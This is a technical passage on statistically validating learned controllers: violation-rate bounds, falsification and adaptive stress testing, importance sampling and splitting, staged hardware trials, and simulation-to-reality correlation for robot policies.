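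Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, extended an earlier OpenAI benchmark called Safety Gym. Simulated robots drive to goals, push boxes or press buttons. They incur a cost when they enter a hazardous area, touch a pillar or a fragile object, or cross a boundary. With c(t) as the cost at step t, a controller is acceptable if

E[Σ γᵗ c(t)] ≤ b

where E is the average over rollouts, b is the permitted cost and γ is a discount factor below 1, which gives later costs less weight. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. A controller can therefore satisfy the formal constraint and still violate limits late in a long rollout.

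The permitted cost is often above zero. *Safe CoR* (2024) sets it at 0.025 for a navigation task and 0.02 for a button task. If these are averages per step, a robot can violate the constraint in 25 of every 1,000 steps and still meet the navigation limit. The reference controller in the running example would have a cost of 1/47 of that limit, although it violates its constraint in 40% of rollouts.

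Costs from different tasks aren't directly comparable either. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which uses Safety-Gymnasium to test a method for strict constraints, notes that the scale of the cost depends on the task. For tasks with a speed limit, it describes a violation as exceeding the limit, whereas Ji and colleagues define the cost as the robot's speed, so a robot that keeps to the limit still accumulates cost.

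Newer methods still use these tasks. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them alongside a second set of simulated robots and a driving simulator. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses the button, pushing and speed-limit tasks, and notes that a violation either adds cost or ends the rollout. Readers comparing returns and costs between papers therefore need to check that the rollouts ended under the same rule.

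### From a count to a bound

A count of violations is only a sample, so the true rate can be higher or lower. If v of N independent rollouts contain a violation, the upper end of an exact 95% binomial interval is the rate p that solves

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i) = 0.025, with i running from 0 to v

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i rollouts out of N. The left side is the chance of seeing v violations or fewer. The lower end comes from the chance of seeing v or more. For the kite controller with a safety distance of 4 metres, 3 violations in 1,388 runs give a rate of 0.22% and an interval from 0.04% to 0.63%.

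When there are no violations, the sum reduces to (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, the 100 violation-free rollouts of the chemical reactor in the previous section would, on their own, show only that the violation rate is below about 3%.

The same formula gives the number of violation-free rollouts needed for a chosen bound:

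| Upper bound on the violation rate | Rollouts for 95% confidence | Rollouts for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 138,149 |

A 95% confidence level means that a controller whose true rate is above the bound passes the test at most 5% of the time. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes fewer than five times as many rollouts, but making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many. For very low rates, engineers use rare-event methods, which the next section covers.

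N has to be the number of independent rollouts. A thousand rollouts of 1,000 steps produce a million steps, but the steps within a rollout share the same starting state and often the same plant parameters. Treating all the steps as independent tests can make the bound on the violation rate up to 1,000 times too low.

### A bound on the largest violation

Random runs can also bound the size of violations. For each run, the engineer records one number, such as the largest distance past the limit. The largest of these numbers over all N runs is the sample maximum.

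To see what it shows, take the level that a new run would exceed with probability ε. If the sample maximum is below this level, every one of the N runs must have stayed below it, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. Otherwise, a new run exceeds the sample maximum with probability at most ε. The bound therefore holds with confidence 1 − δ if

(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, N must be at least 13,809. At least 99.9% of new runs will then stay at or below the sample maximum, with a one-in-a-million chance that this bound is wrong. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of state variables or the design of the controller, which is a large advantage over the proofs in the previous section.

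However, the sample maximum is not the worst case. In the running example, 13,809 rollouts of 1,000 steps would probably include a state more than 1.5 from the target. The bound implies that at most one new rollout in 1,000 will go beyond the sample maximum, but it doesn't limit how far beyond. Normally distributed disturbances can push the state any distance from the target.

The sample maximum also depends on a single extreme run, so one violation is enough to fail an otherwise good controller. Karg and colleagues therefore allow the engineer to discard a fixed number of the worst runs in exchange for a larger sample. For the four kite controllers, they wanted a violation rate of at most 2% and a one-in-a-million chance of error. This would have required 753 runs with no discards, but they chose to discard three and used 1,388. A controller with a true violation rate of 0.2% would pass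 the 753-run test only about 22% of the time and the 1,388-run test about 70% of the time. The controllers with safety distances of 4 and 6 metres passed.

The same method can be applied to measures other than violations. Karg and colleagues used it on the kite's pull and found that, with a safety distance of 4 metres, at most 2% of runs would have an average pull below 111 kN, which is half the average over all runs.

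### The conditions behind the rate

These bounds hold only for new runs drawn in the same way as the test runs. The reference controller's violation rate changes greatly with the disturbances:

| Disturbances | Steps outside the limit | 1,000-step rollouts with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.25, independent at each step | 0.053% | 40% |
| Standard deviation 0.30, independent at each step | 0.39% | 97% |
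| Standard deviation 0.25, constant during each rollout | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Making the disturbances 20% larger raises the share of violating steps about sevenfold. The third row keeps the original size but replaces the changing disturbances with a steady one, which drives the state towards twice the disturbance's size. The share of violating steps rises by a factor of 85, but the share of rollouts with a violation falls from 40% to 4.5%. An engineer who measured the size of the disturbances correctly but ignored their timing would get both rates wrong.

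To test how much their result depended on the sampling distribution, Karg and colleagues repeated the 1,388 runs with three other distributions for the kite's starting position, its aerodynamics and the average wind speed. The controller with a safety distance of 4 metres had one violation under each of the first two and three under the last, so it passed every time. Under the last distribution, which produces occasional extreme values, the clearance in the fourth-worst run fell from 32 to 4 centimetres. They didn't vary the distributions of the short-term turbulence or the sensor noise, so the test doesn't show how sensitive the controller is to those.

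The choice of what to vary can also change which controller looks best. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, a controller trained against an opponent that disturbed its actions was robust to noise on those actions but less robust to a change in pole length.

An overall violation rate can hide differences between conditions. A rate of 1% could mean that every starting state leads to a violation once in 100 runs, or that 1% of starting states always do. Grouping the results by starting state and plant parameters shows which is closer to the truth.

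### Tuning on the test runs

The bounds also require the developer to choose the controller before drawing the test runs. Suppose a developer tests 20 controllers, each with a true violation rate of 1% and each on its own 299 random rollouts. Each controller has a 5% chance of completing the test without a violation, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developer reports only a controller that passed, the claim of "below 1% with 95% confidence" probably results from the selection.

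Karg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of error, δ, by the number of controllers. The developer then needs 597 violation-free rollouts with 20 controllers, instead of 299, and 986 with 1,000 controllers. The correction also holds if all the controllers are tested under the same drawn conditions, which helps when drawing them takes a lot of computation.

However, the list of controllers has to be complete before the test. If the developer retrains the network on the failed runs and repeats the test with the same runs, the new controller depends on the test data and the correction no longer applies. In the extreme case, a network could learn the right actions for exactly those runs and pass without improving on any others. The developer can use the failed runs for training but must then draw new runs for the final test.

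### 150,000 runs of a simulated reactor

*Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* applies the sample-maximum bound to a chemical reactor controlled by a trained network. The network replaces both a predictive controller and the program that estimates the reactor's state. It receives noisy measurements of only one chemical's concentration and sets the temperature of the cooling jacket. The researchers trained eight networks and selected one using eight runs that were separate from the final test data.

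Each test run lasted 80 steps of half an hour. Before it began, the original controller brought the reactor close to a randomly chosen concentration between 2.4 and 4.6 kilomoles per cubic metre. The network then took over and had to bring it to 3.5. A run was successful if it met two conditions at every step:

- The temperature stayed between 310 and 400 kelvins and the concentration between 0 and 8.
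- A learned Lyapunov function decreased as required over two steps, with an allowance for measurement noise.

The second condition lets the function rise for one step if it falls enough at the next.

The researchers wanted to show, with a joint confidence of 99.9999%, that the state limits and the stability condition would each be violated in at most 0.01% of runs. This required 145,087 runs, and they carried out 150,000. Neither condition failed in any of them, so both bounds hold at that confidence level.

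The state limits were probably an easy test. No run came closer than 2.5 to a limit, in a measure that puts kelvins and concentrations on the same scale. This figure probably reflects the starting states, since the lower limit on concentration is zero and some runs started at about 2.5. The sample maximum for the stability condition was much closer to failure, at −0.00002, although the terms in that condition become small near the target.

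The bound covers 40 hours of operation on the model used for training, starting from states that the original controller had already steadied. It doesn't cover a wrong reaction rate, a faulty sensor or a start far from the usual range. The paper's stability theorem also requires the condition to hold on every possible trajectory, so the runs support it only as a statement about probability.

A smaller test in the same paper shows the benefit of testing several controllers from the same starting states. The researchers weakened the original controller by letting it plan only one step ahead, then trained one network purely to imitate it and another with the added stability terms. From 2,000 random starting states, all three controllers succeeded in 1,208 cases and all three failed in 691. In the other 101 cases, only the network with the stability terms succeeded. Because all three started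 from the same states, the difference can't be due to one controller getting easier ones.

### 35,000 trajectories for an impact wrench

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) used a different definition of success. An impact wrench tightens bolts with a rotating hammer that strikes up to 40 times a second. If the hammer rebounds too far, it hits the end of its grooves, which causes harmful vibration and wear. A predictive controller can prevent this, but it took 116 milliseconds on average to calculate an action on a desktop processor, and the wrench needs one every millisecond, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the controller.

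The network controlled the system in 35,000 simulated trajectories from random starting states. At every step, its outputs were compared with what the predictive controller would have done in the same state. A trajectory counted as successful if the network's outputs never differed from the predictive controller's by more than 2% of each output's full range. This happened in 97.99% of trajectories.

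Benazet and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, to calculate the margin of error. At 99% confidence, it is

√(ln(2/0.01)/(2 × 35,000)) = 0.0087

so the true success rate is at least 97.12%, just above the 97% they required. An exact binomial interval would be much narrower, with a lower end of about 97.8%, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the fact that rates near 100% vary less from sample to sample.

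This bound applies to imitation error, so it doesn't give a violation rate. A trajectory with a 3% error may keep the hammer within its limit while one with a 1% error may not, since the predictive controller itself treats the limit as a soft constraint that it can violate for a penalty. The success rate also depends on trajectory length. If each trajectory covers a single interval between impacts, about 27 milliseconds, a 2% failure rate would mean an error above the threshold roughly every 1.3 seconds of use.

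Benazet and colleagues checked the hammer's limit separately in a simulation of 40 consecutive impacts. The network and the predictive controller both stayed within the limit, while an ordinary speed controller violated it repeatedly. Even if the impacts were independent, 40 impacts without a violation would only put an upper bound of about 7% on the violation rate per impact.

Benazet and colleagues also ran the network on a real wrench. The speed controller ran for half a second, then the network ran for one second. The resistance was moderate, so neither broke the limit, and the run couldn't show whether the network is safer. It did reveal an error the simulations had missed. The angle between the hammer and its drive shaft at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2, which they attribute to a mismatch between the model and the hardware.

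## Directed search for the worst case

Random rollouts can miss a failure that is easy to cause on purpose. Suppose the running example starts at x = 0 with the reference controller, and each disturbance is drawn uniformly from −0.6 to 0.6. Three full-size disturbances in the same direction take the state to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, past the limit |x| ≤ 1. Random disturbances can break the limit at the third step only if they share a direction and their sizes exceed 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55 in turn, and most combinations that meet these conditions still fall short. Random sampling therefore breaks the limit at the third step in only about 1 run in 5,200.

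Measuring such a rate by plain sampling takes many runs. If a failure has probability p, N runs contain about pN failures, and this count typically varies by √(pN), so the relative error is about 1/√(pN). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/p runs. That is about 520,000 runs in this example and 10 billion for a failure with probability one in 100 million.

A directed search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance that breaks the specification, most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable one, and failure probability estimation calculates how often failures occur. The methods it surveys treat the controller as a black box, so they also work on networks too large for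 a proof.

### Scoring a near miss

A directed search needs a score that falls as a run gets closer to failing, because pass/fail results give it no guidance until the first failure. For the limit |x| ≤ 1, the score can be the smallest value of 1 − |x(t)| during the run. A run without disturbances scores 1, a run in which |x| peaks at 0.9 scores 0.1, and the run with three full-size pushes scores −0.05.

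Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing specifications about quantities that change over time. It also gives rules for calculating this kind of score, which is called robustness. A basic statement such as "speed ≤ 120" has the score 120 − speed at each moment. Longer specifications combine these scores:

- "Always A" over an interval takes the lowest score of A in that interval.
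- "Eventually A" takes the highest.
- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.

A positive result means that the run meets the specification, and a negative one means that it breaks it.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. With full throttle at first and none later, the speed peaks at 119.6 within that time, for a score of +0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, for a score of −0.21. In the first run, the car also passes 120 just after the 20 seconds end, but the score stays positive because the specification doesn't cover that period.

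A badly designed score can misdirect the search. If a specification combines engine speeds in the thousands of revolutions per minute with road speeds in the tens, engine speed can dominate the score. Engineers can rescale the quantities, but Corso and colleagues point out that the ranges may not be known in advance. Scores for quantities that change in whole steps, such as the selected gear, can also stay flat over large regions, giving the search no information about which changes help.

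### Propose, simulate, score, update

A falsification algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Propose a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.
2. Simulate the closed loop.
3. Calculate the robustness score, and stop if it is negative.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next proposal.

In the running example, suppose the first proposal is the pushes 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, which score 0.7. Changing the third push to 0.6 lowers the score to 0.4. Changing the second push as well lowers it to 0.05, and then changing the first lowers it to −0.05, so the search finds a failure in four simulations. Trying both 0.6 and −0.6 for each push would have taken seven.

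This rule can get stuck on harder problems, where every small change raises the score even though a failure exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing, a common alternative, accepts a proposal that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), where β controls how often this happens. Evolutionary algorithms instead keep a population of proposals and combine the best ones.

These optimisers need only the score of each run, but the number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the run's length. Corso and colleagues describe two alternatives for long runs. Path-planning methods build a tree of states and extend it towards failure, which usually requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state. Reinforcement learning trains an opponent that chooses each disturbance from the current state, though it may need many simulations.

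The search can also use a neural-network controller's internal activity. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, which keeps inputs that increase the measured coverage of the network's behaviour, then searches near promising inputs for lower robustness scores.

### Neural-network controllers in a falsification contest

ARCH-COMP, the verification competition described in the section on proofs, also has a falsification category. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmarks, two of which have neural-network controllers. One controller positions a levitating magnet. Whenever the position error exceeds a tolerance, it must fall back within that tolerance within two seconds and stay there for one second. The other controls a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the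 last five seconds of a 35-second run.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared the competition's results with their own method, in which a large language model proposes the inputs. The model receives the specification, the names of the signals and the results of up to ten earlier runs. Each method made ten attempts at each specification. The table shows how many attempts found a failure and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those attempts:

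| Specification | Best competition tool | Language model | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, speed limit (no neural network) | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| Magnet, return to tolerance | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| Magnet, different tolerance | 10 (30.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Magnet, overshoot and settling | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| Steam condenser | 10 (45.1) | 0 | 0 |

The language model had at most 100 simulations per attempt, compared with 1,500 for the other methods, which may have lowered its success rates. But even allowing for this limit, it did worse than random sampling on the first magnet specification. Random sampling needed an average of 38.6 simulations to find a failure, so it would find none within 100 simulations only about 7% of the time, whereas the language model found none in nine out of ten attempts.

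The language model did best where the signal names revealed what to do. For the car, it immediately proposed full throttle and no brake. A smaller model needed an average of 1.4 simulations with the names and the specification, and 25.2 without them.

This doesn't explain its success on the magnet's overshoot specification, because the smaller model also broke that specification on the first simulation without any names. A very regular input, such as a constant signal, may be enough to break it, and a language model readily generates such inputs while random sampling almost never does.

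### The most likely failure

Falsification stops at any failure, however improbable. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, a solver chooses the disturbances, and the simulator returns their likelihood and whether a failure has occurred. The solver, usually a reinforcement-learning algorithm, maximises a total reward of the form

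Σ log p(w(t)) − (a penalty if the run ends without a failure)

where p(w(t)) is the probability, or probability density, of the disturbance at step t. Adding the logarithms gives the log probability of the whole sequence, if the disturbances are independent. The penalty can be the miss distance, which is how far the run was from failing, so that near misses earn more than harmless runs.

With uniform disturbances, every sequence is equally likely. If the disturbances in the running example are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, the most likely way to reach the limit at the third step is a series of growing pushes of 0.19, 0.38 and 0.76. The later pushes are larger because the loop halves the effect of each earlier push at every step. This sequence is 5.7 times as likely as three equal pushes of 0.57, which reach the same state.

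A fixed penalty has to exceed 6.1. The most likely sequence is three zero pushes, and the failing sequence has a log probability 6.1 lower, so with a smaller penalty the solver would do best by never causing a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, describe a similar problem, in which a search rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those. They simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who crosses the road. Their method found failures without using the distance between the car and the pedestrian as a guide, including in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods couldn't solve.

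*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the approach to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions and advises how to avoid them. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the system's developers. The study also compared ACAS X with the existing system, TCAS, and the results became part of the certification case for ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the approach to road vehicles and reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and found them more efficiently.

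### Importance sampling

A search produces failures much more often than normal operation would, so the share of its runs that fail is not a failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this. The engineer draws runs from a distribution q that favours failures and gives each failing run the weight p/q, which is its probability in normal operation divided by its probability in the test. The estimate is

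P(failure) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(run)/q(run), summed over the runs that fail

In the running example with uniform disturbances, suppose each run uses one randomly chosen direction, with the first push drawn between 0.4 and 0.6, the second between 0.5 and 0.6 and the third between 0.55 and 0.6. One run in six breaks the limit. Each failure has a weight of 1/864, so the estimate approaches 1/6 × 1/864 = 1/5,184, which is the true failure rate. Reaching 10% relative error takes about 500 runs instead of 520,000.

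The test distribution must be able to produce every failure that can occur in normal operation. If the test above used only positive pushes, its estimate would converge to half the true rate, with no sign of a problem in the results. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports a similar error in an example with three separate failure regions, where one adaptive method missed the third and gave a clearly biased probability. Distributions with heavier tails, which place more samples far from the centre, helped to find it.

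In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used importance sampling on two controllers trained by reinforcement learning, one to keep a simulated humanoid standing and one to drive a simulated car. They trained a second network to predict which starting conditions would lead to failure. The finished humanoid controller failed only about once in 110,000 random runs, which was too rare to train this predictor, so they used data from earlier versions of the controller that failed more often.

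To find a failure, the method draws many starting conditions, runs only the one that the predictor rates most dangerous, and repeats. Across five humanoid controllers, the median number of runs needed was 33, compared with 110,000 for random sampling. For driving, the medians were 5 and 1,000. On the humanoid, replaying the starting conditions that had caused falls during training took a median of about 10,000 runs.

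The predictor can also define the test distribution for importance sampling. Errors in the predictor make the estimate less efficient but not biased, as long as the test distribution gives every possible failure a nonzero probability. However, the method relies on early and finished controllers failing in related ways. If training has removed the old failures and introduced a new kind, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong cases.

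### Splitting a rare event into stages

Importance splitting divides the path to failure into levels, saves the state of each run that reaches a level, and starts several new runs from there. It leaves the disturbance probabilities unchanged. As *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) explains, the failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that get through each level.

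A run in the example can break the limit at the third step only if |x| exceeds 0.4 after the first step and 0.8 after the second. The three stages have the following probabilities:

| Stage | Share of runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Reach \|x\| > 0.4 at step 1 | 1 in 3 |
| From there, reach \|x\| > 0.8 at step 2 | 1 in 24 |
| From there, reach \|x\| > 1 at step 3 | 1 in 72 |

The product is again 1 in 5,184. About 10,000 one-step simulations per stage give a relative error of roughly 10%, so the total is 30,000 steps, compared with about 1.5 million for plain sampling. The simulator must be able to save and restore its state, and the levels must be chosen carefully. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) stresses that efficiency depends strongly on them. For example, a single level at 0.4 would leave a second stage with a probability of only 1 in 1,728.

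### Dangerous traffic with known probabilities

The largest reported reductions in testing come from road traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the vehicles around an automated car to create dangerous situations. These vehicles drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that the most critical one makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Because the probability of each manoeuvre is known in both normal and hostile traffic, they could weight every crash by importance sampling.

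Training this network is difficult because most moments in traffic do not affect whether a crash follows. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and connected the critical ones directly. In one comparison, this cut 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

The main simulation used 400-metre trips on a two-lane highway. In normal traffic the car crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of trips, or about one in 6.3 million. Estimating this rate, p, with a 90% confidence interval of ±30% requires about 30/p trips with plain sampling, or 190 million. With the trained traffic, it took 91,000 trips on average, about 2,100 times fewer.

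Crashes were about 20,000 times more common in the trained traffic, but the number of trips needed fell by a smaller factor because the crashes had different weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 trips would have been enough. The trip count leaves out the computation for training the traffic, which used 500 processor cores.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each for plain sampling. The traffic models were simplified, so the results are not crash rates for real roads. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio and used conventional planning software, so the tests evaluated neither traffic detection nor a learned planner.

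When the network trained on data from its own current behaviour, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. Training penalised crashes with large weights, and the network could reduce the penalty by no longer causing those crashes. Keeping the data-collection rule fixed throughout training corrected the underestimate.

### Failures that could not happen in practice

An unrestricted search may combine a sudden gust, a failed sensor and a pedestrian who deliberately steps in front of the car, a scenario so unlikely that a developer could reasonably ignore it. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) found that their search agent learned to set dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and made it stop in the middle of driving. How much this result matters depends on how often such fog occurs and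 whether stopping was the right response.

One way to avoid far-fetched failures is to restrict what the search may change. Corso and colleagues describe a driving study that penalises hostile vehicles for breaking traffic rules. Adaptive stress testing discourages unlikely disturbances. Importance sampling gives them little weight, so even many far-fetched failures add little to the estimated failure rate.

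Both methods need a realistic probability model, including the timing of disturbances, which changed the violation rates in the previous section. If one random gust lasts for all three steps in the example, any push above 0.571 breaks the limit, and the probability of a violation rises from 1 in 5,200 to 1 in 21. A developer who dismissed three large pushes in a row as implausible would be assuming that the pushes were independent.

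### Searches that find nothing

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. On the steam condenser, one tool found a failure in every attempt, while the language model and random sampling found none. An engineer can use several different methods, or test the search on a controller with a known fault, but a failure could still go undetected.

Coverage measures describe how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possible disturbances. Dispersion, one such measure, is the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. Coverage measures are practical only for short runs with few disturbances, because the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of disturbances, just as a grid of states grows with the number of state variables. At a spacing of 0.05, testing every combination takes 15,625 simulations for three pushes and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 12.

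A search can also be part of a statistical test that bounds the failure rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) first searches for failures, then samples from a mixture of a distribution focused on the region it found and a broader one. The mixture keeps the importance weights bounded, so a single unexpected failure can't have an unlimited effect on the estimate.

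Even with the mixture, finding unknown failures can take many runs. Suppose 90% of the samples in the running example come from a search that has found only the positive failures, and 10% come from the original distribution. Only about 5% of 5,000-run tests would include a negative failure, so most estimates would still be close to half the true rate. By the rule of three from the previous section, the 500 ordinary runs could rule out only undiscovered failures with a rate above about 0.6%. Ruling them out entirely requires a proof that covers every permitted disturbance.

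### Failures of the simulator

A search can lower the score by exploiting errors in the simulator. The risk is greater when the search runs on a fast approximate model. ARIsTEO, one of the ARCH-COMP tools, fits such a model to a few runs of the full simulation and searches it for failures. It then repeats each failure on the full simulation. If the failure doesn't occur there, the tool uses the result to improve the approximate model and searches again. The competition's organisers also check that the submitted inputs break the specification.

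Engineers can likewise repeat a failure on a more accurate simulator or, when it is safe, on the real plant. This removes false failures but can't reveal failures that the original simulator can't produce. For example, the controller u = −1.2x from the first section is unstable with one step of delay, but a search on the exact model, which has no delay, would miss this, as random rollouts do. If the engineer lets the search delay the measurement by one step, two full-size pushes take the state to 0.6 and then 1.32.

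## Tests on hardware and in operation

A directed search can include a delay only if the engineer thinks to add one. Real equipment has delays, rounding and faults whether or not anyone has modelled them. Engineers therefore usually bring a controller to the plant in stages, replacing more of the simulation with real parts each time:

| Stage | What is real | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | A first check of the control rule on a simulated plant |
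| Software-in-the-loop | The program that will run on the plant | Rounding and programming errors |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The control computer, and sometimes sensors or actuators | Computing time, communication delays, actuator limits |
| Shadow running | The plant and its sensors, while another controller acts | Sensor noise and faults, real operating conditions |
| Limited authority | The whole loop, within tight limits and with a fallback controller | The plant's response to the learned controller |
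| Full operation | The whole loop | Wear and rare conditions |

Small hardware effects can change how a loop behaves. Suppose the sensor in the running example, with the reference controller u = −0.7x and no disturbance, rounds x to the nearest 0.1. Any state within 0.05 of the target then reads as zero, so the controller does nothing and the state grows by 20% per step until the reading changes. Instead of settling, the state keeps moving within about 0.06 of the target. A constant sensor error of 0.1 moves the resting point by 0.14. If wear halves the actuator's strength, the loop is still stable, but deviations shrink by only 15% per step instead of 50%.

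Timing tests belong to the hardware-in-the-loop stage, and they matter because a late action uses up part of the loop's delay margin. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The network had to set new coil voltages 10,000 times a second, and other tasks took up half of each 100-microsecond cycle, leaving it 50 microseconds. The researchers compiled the network into code for the machine's control system and ran an extensive automated benchmark to check that it always finished in that time.

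In shadow running, the learned controller receives live measurements and engineers record its actions, but the existing controller runs the plant. This can reveal a missing sensor signal, a program crash or an action outside the permitted range. However, comparing the two controllers' actions gives only a static score. Gains of 0.15 and 1.25 would score equally well in shadow running, as they do on recorded data, although a gain of 0.15 makes the loop unstable.

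The learned controller first affects the plant in the limited-authority stage. Engineers may restrict it to small actions, short periods or set-points for existing controllers, with a fallback controller ready to take over. This makes the trial safer but can hide a bad controller. Suppose a controller with the gain of 0.15 runs the example plant, and the reference controller takes over whenever |x| exceeds 0.5 and hands back once |x| is below 0.1. The state grows for about 43 steps, the fallback shrinks it in three, and the cycle repeats. The state never comes near its limit of 1, even though an unstable controller runs the plant more than 90% of the time. A trial report therefore needs to give the number of takeovers as well as the violations.

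### Robot policies in simulation and on the robot

The early stages are informative only if simulated results carry over to the plant. Robotics researchers measure this by running the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot, then comparing the success rates. They usually report the Pearson correlation and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures errors in the simulator's ranking of the policies.

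*SimFoundry* (2026) describes how to calculate MMRV. For each policy, researchers find the policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and note the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. MMRV is the average of these differences. For example, suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real attempts, and the simulator swaps the first two. The differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so MMRV is about 0.13.

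*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) used both measures for SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two real robot set-ups, and found a strong relation between simulated and real performance. Papers on several later simulators also report high correlations. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four types of policy on three tasks. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs the real scene in simulation, reports 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, with no ranking mistakes among three policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a neural network. Its results for eight policies had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots.

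These figures come from papers that each present their own simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators and found much weaker agreement. It tested five policies that take camera images and written instructions, on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. The researchers changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and calculated the rank correlation between simulated and real success:

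| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the scene | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Layout of the objects | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Objects to handle | 0.50 | – | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Under changes in appearance, the policy GR00T N1.7 performed best on the real robot but ranked fourth in VLA-Arena. π0-FAST came last on the real robot but ranked second in VLA-Arena.

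VLA-Arena and REALM identified the best policy more reliably than these correlations suggest. Both ranked π0.5 first under all four changes, and on the real robot it was first under three of them and second under the other. The real rankings are also uncertain. Each policy had five real rollouts per task under each change, or at most 45 over the nine tasks, so its success rate has a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points.

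SIMPLER's low average is consistent with the 2024 results because the newer study used a different robot and different policies and tasks. A high correlation on one set of policies and tasks is therefore weak evidence that a simulator will rank other policies correctly on other tasks.

Of the three simulators, only REALM reproduced which changes did the most harm on the real robot. There, new objects lowered success most, followed by a new layout, new wording and a new appearance. In VLA-Arena, layout changes were much more harmful than new objects, so a developer using it might work on the wrong weakness. Fine-tuning the policies on a small amount of REALM data raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, but according to the paper, too much fine-tuning can hide how well a policy generalises.

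Many of these comparisons involve few policies. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulator against reality on a single task, where two policies succeeded in both settings and a third failed in both. Ranking three policies at random gives the right order one time in six. *H2RBench* (2026) has four methods for each task, which the paper describes as too few for a stable rank correlation, so it combines 16 method-task pairs into one calculation.

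Combining tasks can produce a high correlation between simulated and real success rates even when the simulator ranks the methods incorrectly on every task. Suppose two methods succeed in 90% and 80% of real attempts on an easy task, and in 20% and 10% on a hard one. If the simulator swaps their success rates on both tasks, the Pearson correlation over the four pairs is still 0.96, because both methods still score much higher on the easy task. H2RBench also reports MMRV for each task, which would reveal the incorrect ranking.

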